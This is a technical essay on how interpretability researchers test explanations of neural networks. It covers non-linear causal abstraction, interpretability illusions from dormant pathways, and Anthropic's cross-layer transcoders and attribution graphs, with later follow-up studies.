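DAS normally uses linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

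- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units in the right order to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
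- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

The result covers interventions that insert values taken from other runs, the kind researchers normally use. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

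In the adding task, a complicated map can make a false hypothesis's predictions come true. Suppose a network adds the last two numbers first, but its hidden layer retains enough information to identify the whole input. A researcher defines a map that works out the input from the activations, then puts the sum of the first two numbers in one coordinate and a code for the entire input in another. On the input (1, 2, 3), the coordinates are 3 and the code for (1, 2, 3). A swap changes the 3 to 9. No input produces this combination, because the code for (1, 2, 3) always appears with a 3. The researcher can therefore define the map to convert the combination back into any unused activations that make the network output 12. The swap then has exactly the predicted effect, although the map, rather than the network, added the first two numbers.

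Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that a program could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, and it does not apply to networks that fail the task, but their experiments investigated both cases.

In the simpler experiment, small networks received four lists of four numbers. The correct output was "true" if the first two lists matched and the last two also matched, or if neither pair matched. The networks were more than 99% accurate. One candidate algorithm checked each pair for equality and then compared the two results. With linear maps, its interchange accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the two equalities are no longer separately available there. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, but it was also over 80% on untrained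 networks with random weights.

Not every algorithm could be aligned in practice. One candidate copied the first list into an intermediate variable and then computed the answer in one step. It scored about 50%, or chance level, with all the maps. Further experiments suggested that the networks retained the first list and that the non-linear map was too small to extract it.

The other experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task called indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps still aligned the algorithm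 with models of all four sizes, and accuracy was 100% for models with random weights. For the two smallest models, accuracy was lower after training than before.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training began. Smaller non-linear maps became perfectly accurate only as training went on. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached 100% only once the model was fully trained.

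With a flexible enough map, even a network that can't do the task gets a high interchange accuracy, so high accuracy is not enough to show that a network uses a given algorithm.

### Restricting the map

One possible reply is to allow only linear maps. The results for the largest Pythia model support this, since a linear map seemed to succeed only to the extent that the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. They also found that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that a linear map can learn part of the task too. A researcher who allows only linear maps would also miss mechanisms that store information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite Róbert Csordás and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store and reproduce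 it using non-linear representations.

Researchers who trained probes had the same problem. A complex probe might learn to compute a property itself rather than find it in the activations, while a simple one might miss a property that is there. They proposed several ways to penalise complexity or to measure how much a probe could memorise, but never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Researchers who use interventions instead of probes still have to decide how much complexity to allow.

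Another reply is to score the map on interventions that were not used to fit it. How much this helps depends on how the new interventions differ from the old ones. The high scores on random networks already came from held-out examples, so new pairs of the same kind are not enough. But when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, interchange accuracy on the test set was low. The map had apparently learned how to make the network produce particular names, not how the network handles names in general. This is good evidence for holding out whole categories of input. For the adding network, a researcher could fit the map using numbers up to 10 and test it on larger ones. A low score would not prove that the network lacks the algorithm, though, because the map might have needed more varied training data.

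The third reply is to make the restriction on maps part of the hypothesis. Without it, the hypothesis is only that some map aligns the algorithm with the network, which is true of every network that meets the theorem's assumptions and so isn't informative about a particular one. The hypothesis that a linear map aligns the algorithm with the third layer can be tested, and the drop in accuracy with linear maps is evidence against it for the equality networks. The success of non-linear maps in the same layer supports only the weaker hypothesis that some map, possibly non-linear, aligns the algorithm with that layer.

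This reply seems the best of the three because it preserves what a failed test has shown. Researchers have to choose which restriction to use, though, and if a linear hypothesis fails, the network may still store the information in another form. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. A researcher can also combine replies by stating the restriction in advance and then testing the map on new categories of input. Even then, the researcher needs to compare the score with the one the same procedure produces on a random network.

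### Dormant pathways

Even a linear map can produce misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined swaps along a single direction in activation space. If a is the base activation, v is a direction of length 1, and p and p′ measure how far the base and source activations extend along v, the patched activation is

a + (p′ − p)v

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The first unit is disconnected, since its value never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it changed. The third carries the signal.

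With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h₃ changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Suppose we instead patch along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The source and base differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, and the formula divides that difference equally between the two units. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the diagonal direction carried x, but in an ordinary run the signal travels through h₃ and h₂ contributes nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

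Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it identifies indirect objects. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that some of the model's attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. An MLP, a block of ordinary units, lies between the two groups of heads and had seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the signal in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. They swapped activations along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model favor the wrong name. They then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from what came next and repeated the swap.

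| What the swap changed | Fall in the model's preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and a fall of more than 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher on average. Removing the disconnected part made little difference in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the MLP. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the MLP activation have no effect on the block's output, so the activation has many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLPs between two components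 that communicate. They regard the direction in the residual stream as a success, and don't reject swaps along single directions altogether.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them helped develop. Their main objection is that sound explanations can also meet this definition of an illusion. They apply the test to h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changing h₂ and h₃ along it leaves the output unchanged. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with only the remainder changes it from 1 to 1.8. The effect is 80% smaller, so the test would classify the sound direction as an illusion.

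This figure depends on the length of the remainder, which is less than 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling the remainder to length 1 would strengthen their case, but the patching formula then gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because this network has only one output and the connected part of every direction lies along the same line. Without rescaling, both directions fail. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network either way. This supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the test does not define illusions correctly, but not their calculation. The test may still be useful in GPT-2, where the connected part of a direction can vary in many dimensions.

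Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They repeated the search and found an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the MLP, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, rather than as a convincing explanation that turned out to be false. A large percentage fall in preference can also come from a small change in probability. If the model's probability for the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the model still chooses the same name. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three that each shifted the preference by half would together change the answer. Both points are fair. The MLP result shows that a swap can have a misleading partial effect, but a researcher who required a high interchange accuracy would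 not have accepted that direction.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed the facts that a larger model recalled, such as the city where a landmark stands. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted and evaluated on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

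Both groups accept that these swaps can produce the predicted effect through pathways that are normally inactive, so the disagreement has narrowed to what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the geometry of the network's representations. Sutter and colleagues report both positions without choosing between them, and note that Frederik Hytting Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) also argued that the verdict depends on how one defines causality. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the activation of alternative pathways among the known failures of causal methods. What one calls an explanation matters less than which hypothesis one wants to test. In the copying network, swapping along either direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but the swap alone does not establish that the network ordinarily uses that direction to carry x.

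Swapping the whole component is a useful check. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ with their source values gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. In GPT-2, swapping one direction within the MLP activation moved the model towards the wrong name, but swapping the entire activation did not. When swapping part of a component changes the output but swapping the whole component does not, the partial swap may have activated a dormant pathway. This check depends on treating the component as a real unit of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the copying network a change of coordinates can make the illusory direction and h₃ exchange roles. In GPT-2, such a change would have to mix activations from different components.

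### States the network never reaches

The intervention tests the copying network with the activations (3, 2, 1), which never occur in an ordinary run, where h₂ is always 0 and h₁ always equals h₃. Makelov and colleagues observed the same problem in GPT-2, where swapping along the MLP direction pushed the block's output outside its ordinary range.

An unfamiliar state may activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, making an idle component look important, or it may hide an important component. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated parts of a language model, later components that were normally inactive sometimes compensated. When this happens, the output changes less than expected, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the ablated part did nothing.

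Interchange interventions reduce the problem because every inserted value comes from a real run. Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that these interventions only create states that inputs can produce. An input can always produce the inserted value, but may not produce its combination with the rest of the base run. Patching h₃, the sound direction, gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. An unnatural state therefore doesn't by itself make an explanation illusory.

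In the first adding network, by contrast, inserting 9 into the base run gives h₁ = 9 and h₂ = 3, the same activations that the input (4, 5, 3) produces. The experimenter can run that input and confirm that the network outputs 12. The existence of such an input is a good reason to trust the result of the swap.

Researchers can't always restrict interventions to natural states, because interventions are informative partly when they separate activations that normally vary together. In the copying network, h₁ and h₃ are equal on every input, so researchers can't tell from ordinary runs which of them determines the output. Similarly, the two small networks with identical middle units differed only when an experimenter gave those units different values. Such a test shows something about how the network is built, but not that the network behaves this way on the inputs it actually receives. A surrogate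 can fail in the unnatural state while predicting every naturally occurring state correctly.

A hypothesis should therefore specify the states it covers, and researchers should measure how far their interventions push activations outside the usual range. The choice of interventions can be as important as the choice of inputs. Asiaee describes a test that selects each coordinate of a surrogate with probability p, then replaces the selected coordinates and their counterparts in the network with values from another run. The test keeps most of the original state at p = 0.1 but replaces about half of it at p = 0.5, which is much more severe. A surrogate that predicts the network well at 0.1 may fail at 0.5, and both scores would be correct for the interventions they cover.

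## Replacement models of language models and the tests they have faced

Every connection between two parts of a replacement model implies a prediction about what an intervention on the target would do. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published replacement models of two language models and tested many of these predictions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

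The researchers replaced the blocks of ordinary units (MLPs) and kept the attention layers. A single unit in an MLP often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because language models represent more concepts than they have units. A diagram of such units would be hard to read, so they trained substitute units, which they call features, to be rarely active, hoping that each would represent one recognisable concept.

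### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, which comes from the residual stream, the network's running total. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the output of the original MLP there, the transcoder computes

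a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) lists the activations of layer ℓ's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of y(ℓ). The encoder E(ℓ) contains one direction for each feature, and a feature's activation depends on how far the residual stream extends along that direction. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The decoder D(k→ℓ) contains the vector that each feature of layer k adds to layer ℓ's output per unit of activation.

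Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh( c × ‖Dᵢ‖ × aᵢ )

The first part sums the squared reconstruction errors of all the layers. The second sums over all the features, where ‖Dᵢ‖ is the overall size of everything feature i writes. Since tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second part roughly counts the active features. The constant c controls how soon tanh levels off, and λ controls how heavily training penalises active features.

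Neither part of the sum involves interventions. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function from the network's, and so could fail on unfamiliar inputs. They hoped to reduce this risk by using varied training text and by requiring the transcoder to match every layer rather than only the final output.

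To build the replacement model, the researchers swapped every MLP for the transcoder's reconstruction of it and ran the result like an ordinary language model. Small errors can compound because each layer receives inputs that differ from those in the transcoder's training data. With the research model's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Ordinary text contains many easy cases, so the 50% is not an estimate of output fidelity on such text.

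It isn't an estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku either. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, but its average reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model. An average of 235 features were active on each token, compared with 88 for the research model.

### Making the surrogate exact on one prompt

A surrogate that often gives a different answer from the network is a poor guide to how the network reached a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for one prompt at a time. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the denominators it uses to rescale the residual stream before each layer, and the difference between each MLP's output and its reconstruction. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, treats the recorded attention patterns and denominators as constants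 and adds the differences to the reconstructions. Its outputs on that prompt then match the original's exactly.

This match is not evidence about mechanism, because the same correction would make any surrogate exact. If p is the input from the original run, a corrected component has the output

ŷ(x) + [ y(p) − ŷ(p) ]

on an input x. When x is p, the two copies of ŷ(p) cancel and leave y(p), however bad the reconstruction is.

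The network in the earlier example computes the absolute difference between two numbers. Suppose a researcher wrongly proposes that it adds them. On the inputs 5 and 3, the network outputs 2 and the surrogate outputs 8, so the correction is −6. The corrected surrogate, x₁ + x₂ − 6, matches the network on these inputs. If the researcher raises the first number to 6, both output 3, so the surrogate passes that test. Raising the second number to 4 instead reveals that the network doesn't add, because the network outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 3.

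Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They measure mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly the replacement model and the original model respond to the same changes.

### Attribution graphs

The researchers then draw the local replacement model's computation on the prompt as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

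A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the effect on t of each unit of that activation. With the attention patterns and denominators fixed, this effect is a sum over the layers at which s writes before t reads:

w(s→t) = Σ d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ) · e(t)

Here d(s, ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ, J(ℓ) describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention carry it to t's layer and position, and e(t) is the direction that t reads. The edges into t add up to t's input before the threshold is applied. For example, if aₛ is 2 and w(s→t) is 1.5, the edge is 3. If the other edges into t add up to −0.5, t's input is 2.5. The graph then predicts that ablating s would lower the input to −0.5 and switch t off.

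This prediction depends on both the surrogate and the original network. The transcoder supplies the list of features and the directions d and e, and it calculates aₛ from the original's residual stream. J comes from the original's weights and its attention patterns on the prompt. The error terms are also measured from the original, and the graph doesn't explain where they come from. An intervention needs to test the transcoder's contribution to the prediction.

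Features can also affect each other through longer chains. To measure this, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They multiply the rescaled edges along each path and add up the paths. If A is the table of rescaled edges, the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. For example, a path with edges of 0.6 and 0.5 contributes 0.3. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. Their usual settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group features with similar roles by hand into what they call supernodes.

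Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than from errors. If the output depends on only one feature and half of that feature's input comes from an error term, the replacement score is 0.5. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for accounting for most of the inputs to important nodes.

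*Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed a single fact in a language model by editing its weights, but kept the transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the changed fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. *Circuit-Diff* attributes the gap between the scores to error terms absorbing what the old transcoder could no longer model. A local replacement model would still match the edited model exactly, even with the old transcoder, because its error terms are computed from a new run of the edited model.

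### Dallas, Texas and Sacramento

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

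The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, then grouped features with related meanings. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to features that promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so it does not suggest that Haiku relies entirely on two-step reasoning.

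To test this description of the surrogate on Haiku itself, the researchers translated each group of features into directions in Haiku's MLP outputs. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations, then measured the other groups and Haiku's answer. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital". Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". Haiku's answers also changed sensibly. It named other state capitals when the "Dallas" features were inhibited, and gave answers that weren't capitals when the "say a capital" features were inhibited.

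The researchers then made the more specific prediction that, if Haiku's answer depends on an intermediate Texas step, replacing Texas with California in that step should change the answer to California's capital. They found features for California by analysing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

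The surrogate supplied the two groups of features, which directions to push them, and the expected answer. Haiku's own later layers produced "Sacramento", and "Austin" would have counted against the prediction. The result is good evidence that changing which U.S. state these activations represent can change the capital that Haiku names. It is weaker evidence about how Haiku produces the capital without intervention, because the inserted activations could have worked through a normally dormant pathway. The inhibition experiments make this less likely, because weakening features that were already active also affected the answer.

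Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not redraw the groups to fit the results. They had more freedom in choosing the strength of the interventions. Similar swaps sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the inserted features did not represent a US state, and the researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit. The graph had not predicted the strength needed, so the swaps support a claim about which answer Haiku gives, but not about how sensitive it is to these features.

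### Results that were almost guaranteed

Since a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, researchers have to choose where to change it. Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs once and hold them at those values. The network then runs normally from the end of the range. Otherwise, a change at layer 2 could affect layer 3 before the experimenters added the feature's effect there, and they would count the effect twice.

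The precaution nearly guarantees some of the predicted results. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a certain word more likely. With attention held fixed, inhibiting A will almost inevitably inhibit B, because the experiment repeats much of the arithmetic that produced the edge from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues call such direct effects "nearly forced" and regard the later effects on C and the word as the real test. In the Dallas case, "Texas" may have been partly guaranteed to weaken when "Dallas" was inhibited, but the change to "Sacramento" was not guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues likewise treat effects on the network's outputs as the most important evidence.

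Other choices made positive results more likely. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually changed whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effects. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They describe their choice of intervention strength as somewhat ad hoc, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output. These choices are reasonable for finding out whether an effect exists, but the largest of several effects overstates what a typical intervention would do.

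A comparison with unrelated features would make the successes more informative. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) specifies one such control, a random set of features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. If changing those features had the same effect, the labels would not explain the effect.

An experiment on addition tested the graphs in finer detail. Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95. In the graph, one pathway estimates the size of the sum, while another combines the 6 and the 9 to find that the sum ends in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway weakened and the size pathway remained mostly intact, as predicted. Haiku's answer changed to 98. It would give this answer if it still estimated a sum in the nineties but added 9 to itself to get the last digit.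 But when they inhibited the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. The experiment supports the separation into two pathways, but not the explanation that Haiku reached 98 by adding 9 to itself.

### How well the graphs predicted interventions

Case studies show that some predictions succeed, but not how often. To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted these changes better than its direct edges or the size of its activation.

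They then tested the predicted influence of one feature on another. On a different set of 20 prompts, they ablated each feature over a range of three layers and recorded the activations of later features. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that ranking the feature pairs by either measure gives the same order. Few pairs had high predicted influence but no effect, or the reverse.

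The correlation does not show whether the graphs correctly predicted increases and decreases, because influence has no sign and the researchers used absolute values for the effects. The direct effects that were nearly guaranteed probably also raised the correlation. It is still evidence that the graphs help identify which features affect each other.

The most demanding test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model. Some changes altered earlier features, and others added other directions to the residual stream. The researchers held attention fixed in both models, subtracted each model's unchanged run from its changed run, and compared the differences at every later layer.

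One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two models' responses was about 0.8, which means an angle of about 37 degrees between them. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The appendix gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across layers for the research model. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Predictions remained reasonably good for a few layers but became much worse further on. The predicted direction of the response gradually became less accurate, and its predicted size could be badly wrong.

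Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed denominators caused much of the error in size. In the original network, a large addition to the residual stream also increases the denominator, which shrinks the signal that later layers receive. The local replacement model keeps the old denominator, so it lacks this damping.

Larger transcoders reconstructed ordinary activations better, but the largest ones predicted the direction of responses slightly worse and made larger errors in predicting the size of those responses. This is a strong reason to measure mechanistic faithfulness separately, since a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error would have expected the largest transcoders to do best.

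These results are largely compatible with the success with Sacramento, because the claim about Sacramento requires only that a large push makes one answer more likely than the others. A surrogate can predict that correctly even if it is wrong about the size of most intermediate changes. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level. They would like to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. Their graphs imply such predictions, but the tests don't support confidence in them when the features are many layers apart.

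Cross-layer features may add an error of their own. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at layer 1, which made the graph easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If these features also reinforce each other in the original network, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

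### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warn that their published cases are successes and that each covers only a small part of the network's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues give examples of what goes wrong with other prompts.

The most obvious omission from attribution graphs is how the network computes its attention patterns, which the graphs treat as given. One prompt mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", which Haiku follows with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the network attended to that word. Research on small transformers suggests that an induction head found the earlier "Aunt", but the graph leaves out this step.

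The same omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question. Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but not to anything that explained why 1945 was correct. The researchers looked further and found three features that seemed to mark correct answers. Interventions showed that these features were important, but the researchers could only guess how attention used them.

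The interventions do not fill this gap, because the researchers also held attention at its recorded values during those experiments. A prediction that succeeded under this condition might fail if attention could change.

Some graphs consist largely of error nodes. The researchers gave Haiku a request for malicious software, disguised with scrambled letters and erratic capitals, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them. The transcoder could be expected to reconstruct this request poorly, because the request was unlike most of its training data.

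By default, a graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan because the "can't answer" features stay off, but the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The comparison worked because they already had a hypothesis about what might be missing.

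Labels can be wrong as well. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition features from examples of text, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They found the mistake by checking every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and a feature about refusal can't be checked this exhaustively. Labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so the label "say during" would have to refer to a group of narrower features.

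### Replacement models since 2025

Anthropic has since replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku with newer models, and the correlations and errors measured on it may not apply to them. Researchers later extended the method to other networks, including open ones that outsiders can examine.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in the original activations. Attribution graphs built from them had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. One example graph from Anthropic's research model had lower scores, 0.61 and 0.80 respectively, but the networks and prompts differ. Both scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors, so they don't establish that the original network would respond to interventions as the graph predicts.

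*ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of attribution graphs, returned to the Dallas question with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 52.7% probability and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" produced "Texas" with 93.4% probability. These results fit an account in which the network identifies the state separately from its capital. However, many groups with labels about other states and their capitals hardly affected the answer, so a plausible label does not reliably show that a group matters.

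Replacing MLPs is also difficult in networks that classify images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to that of the original network when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer at every position. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders behaved very similarly in this test.

### Testing the graphs on an image generator

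In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built replacement models for FLUX.1[schnell], a network that turns a written prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. One part of the network processes the text, another processes the image, and attention passes information between them. The researchers trained a separate transcoder for each part in each of 16 layers.

When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs without corrections, the resulting image data had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original. The images kept the overall composition but differed in fine details. With corrections applied at one step at a time, the average was at least 0.985, and the remaining difference came only from rounding errors. As in language models, the corrections raised the similarity without explaining the mechanism any better.

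The graphs attributed most influence to the text at the first step and to the image at the last. Over 20 examples, the text's share fell from 89.9% to 5.4%. This implies that changing text features should affect the image only in the early steps. The researchers inhibited the features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three random starting points each. Inhibiting them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while inhibiting them in the last two removed it from none. The annotators did not know which condition each image came from. The results matched the prediction, although earlier research without circuits had already found that text matters mainly at the start.

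Another graph contained a feature that responds to the word "dog" and seems to suppress features for cats. The graph implied that inverting this feature alone would not turn a dog into a cat, because other features represent the dog. As predicted, none of the 36 images showed a cat. Inhibiting only the dog features produced one cat in 36 images. Inhibiting those features and inverting the suppressor produced a cat in 36.1% of images, but the combined experiment used different intervention strengths, so the suppressor may not account for the whole increase.

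The researchers also tested whether the graph identifies better features than a simpler method would. FLUX tends to colour familiar objects red even when the prompt specifies another colour, such as white for a stop sign. To correct this, they inhibited a feature for red and three other features. They chose those three in several ways and tested each choice on eight prompts, with 30 random starting points per prompt.

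| How they chose the other three features | Images with the requested colour | Images with the object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

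Choosing features from the graph and choosing features that are often active together did not differ significantly in producing the requested colour. The second method needs no graph and no account of which feature affects which, so changing the colour is weak evidence for the graph's arrows. Better evidence for them is that the graph's features destroyed fewer objects, although they still destroyed the blue strawberry in all 30 attempts. The graph's features also had an advantage, since they had already worked well on three of the eight prompts.

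The interventions were extreme. In the colour experiment, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by −80, which may produce states far outside the network's normal range. The graphs are also incomplete. For features in the image part, other features in a simplified graph accounted for 46% of the input the graph was meant to explain, and error terms accounted for 30%.

### Two conditions for planning ahead

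Claims about planning show why researchers have to specify what a feature does before testing it. In the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it wrote the second line, and changing those features changed the rhyme. But a feature that predicts a later word isn't necessarily part of a plan. For example, a network that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan, even though its next several outputs are easy to predict.

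*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a network plans without writing the plan down. An internal representation of a future word or concept must cause the network to produce that word or concept later. The same representation must also cause the network to produce earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a network might represent "Austin" while it reads "The capital of Texas", causing it to write "Austin" after "is". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the network would write "is" whatever the capital was.

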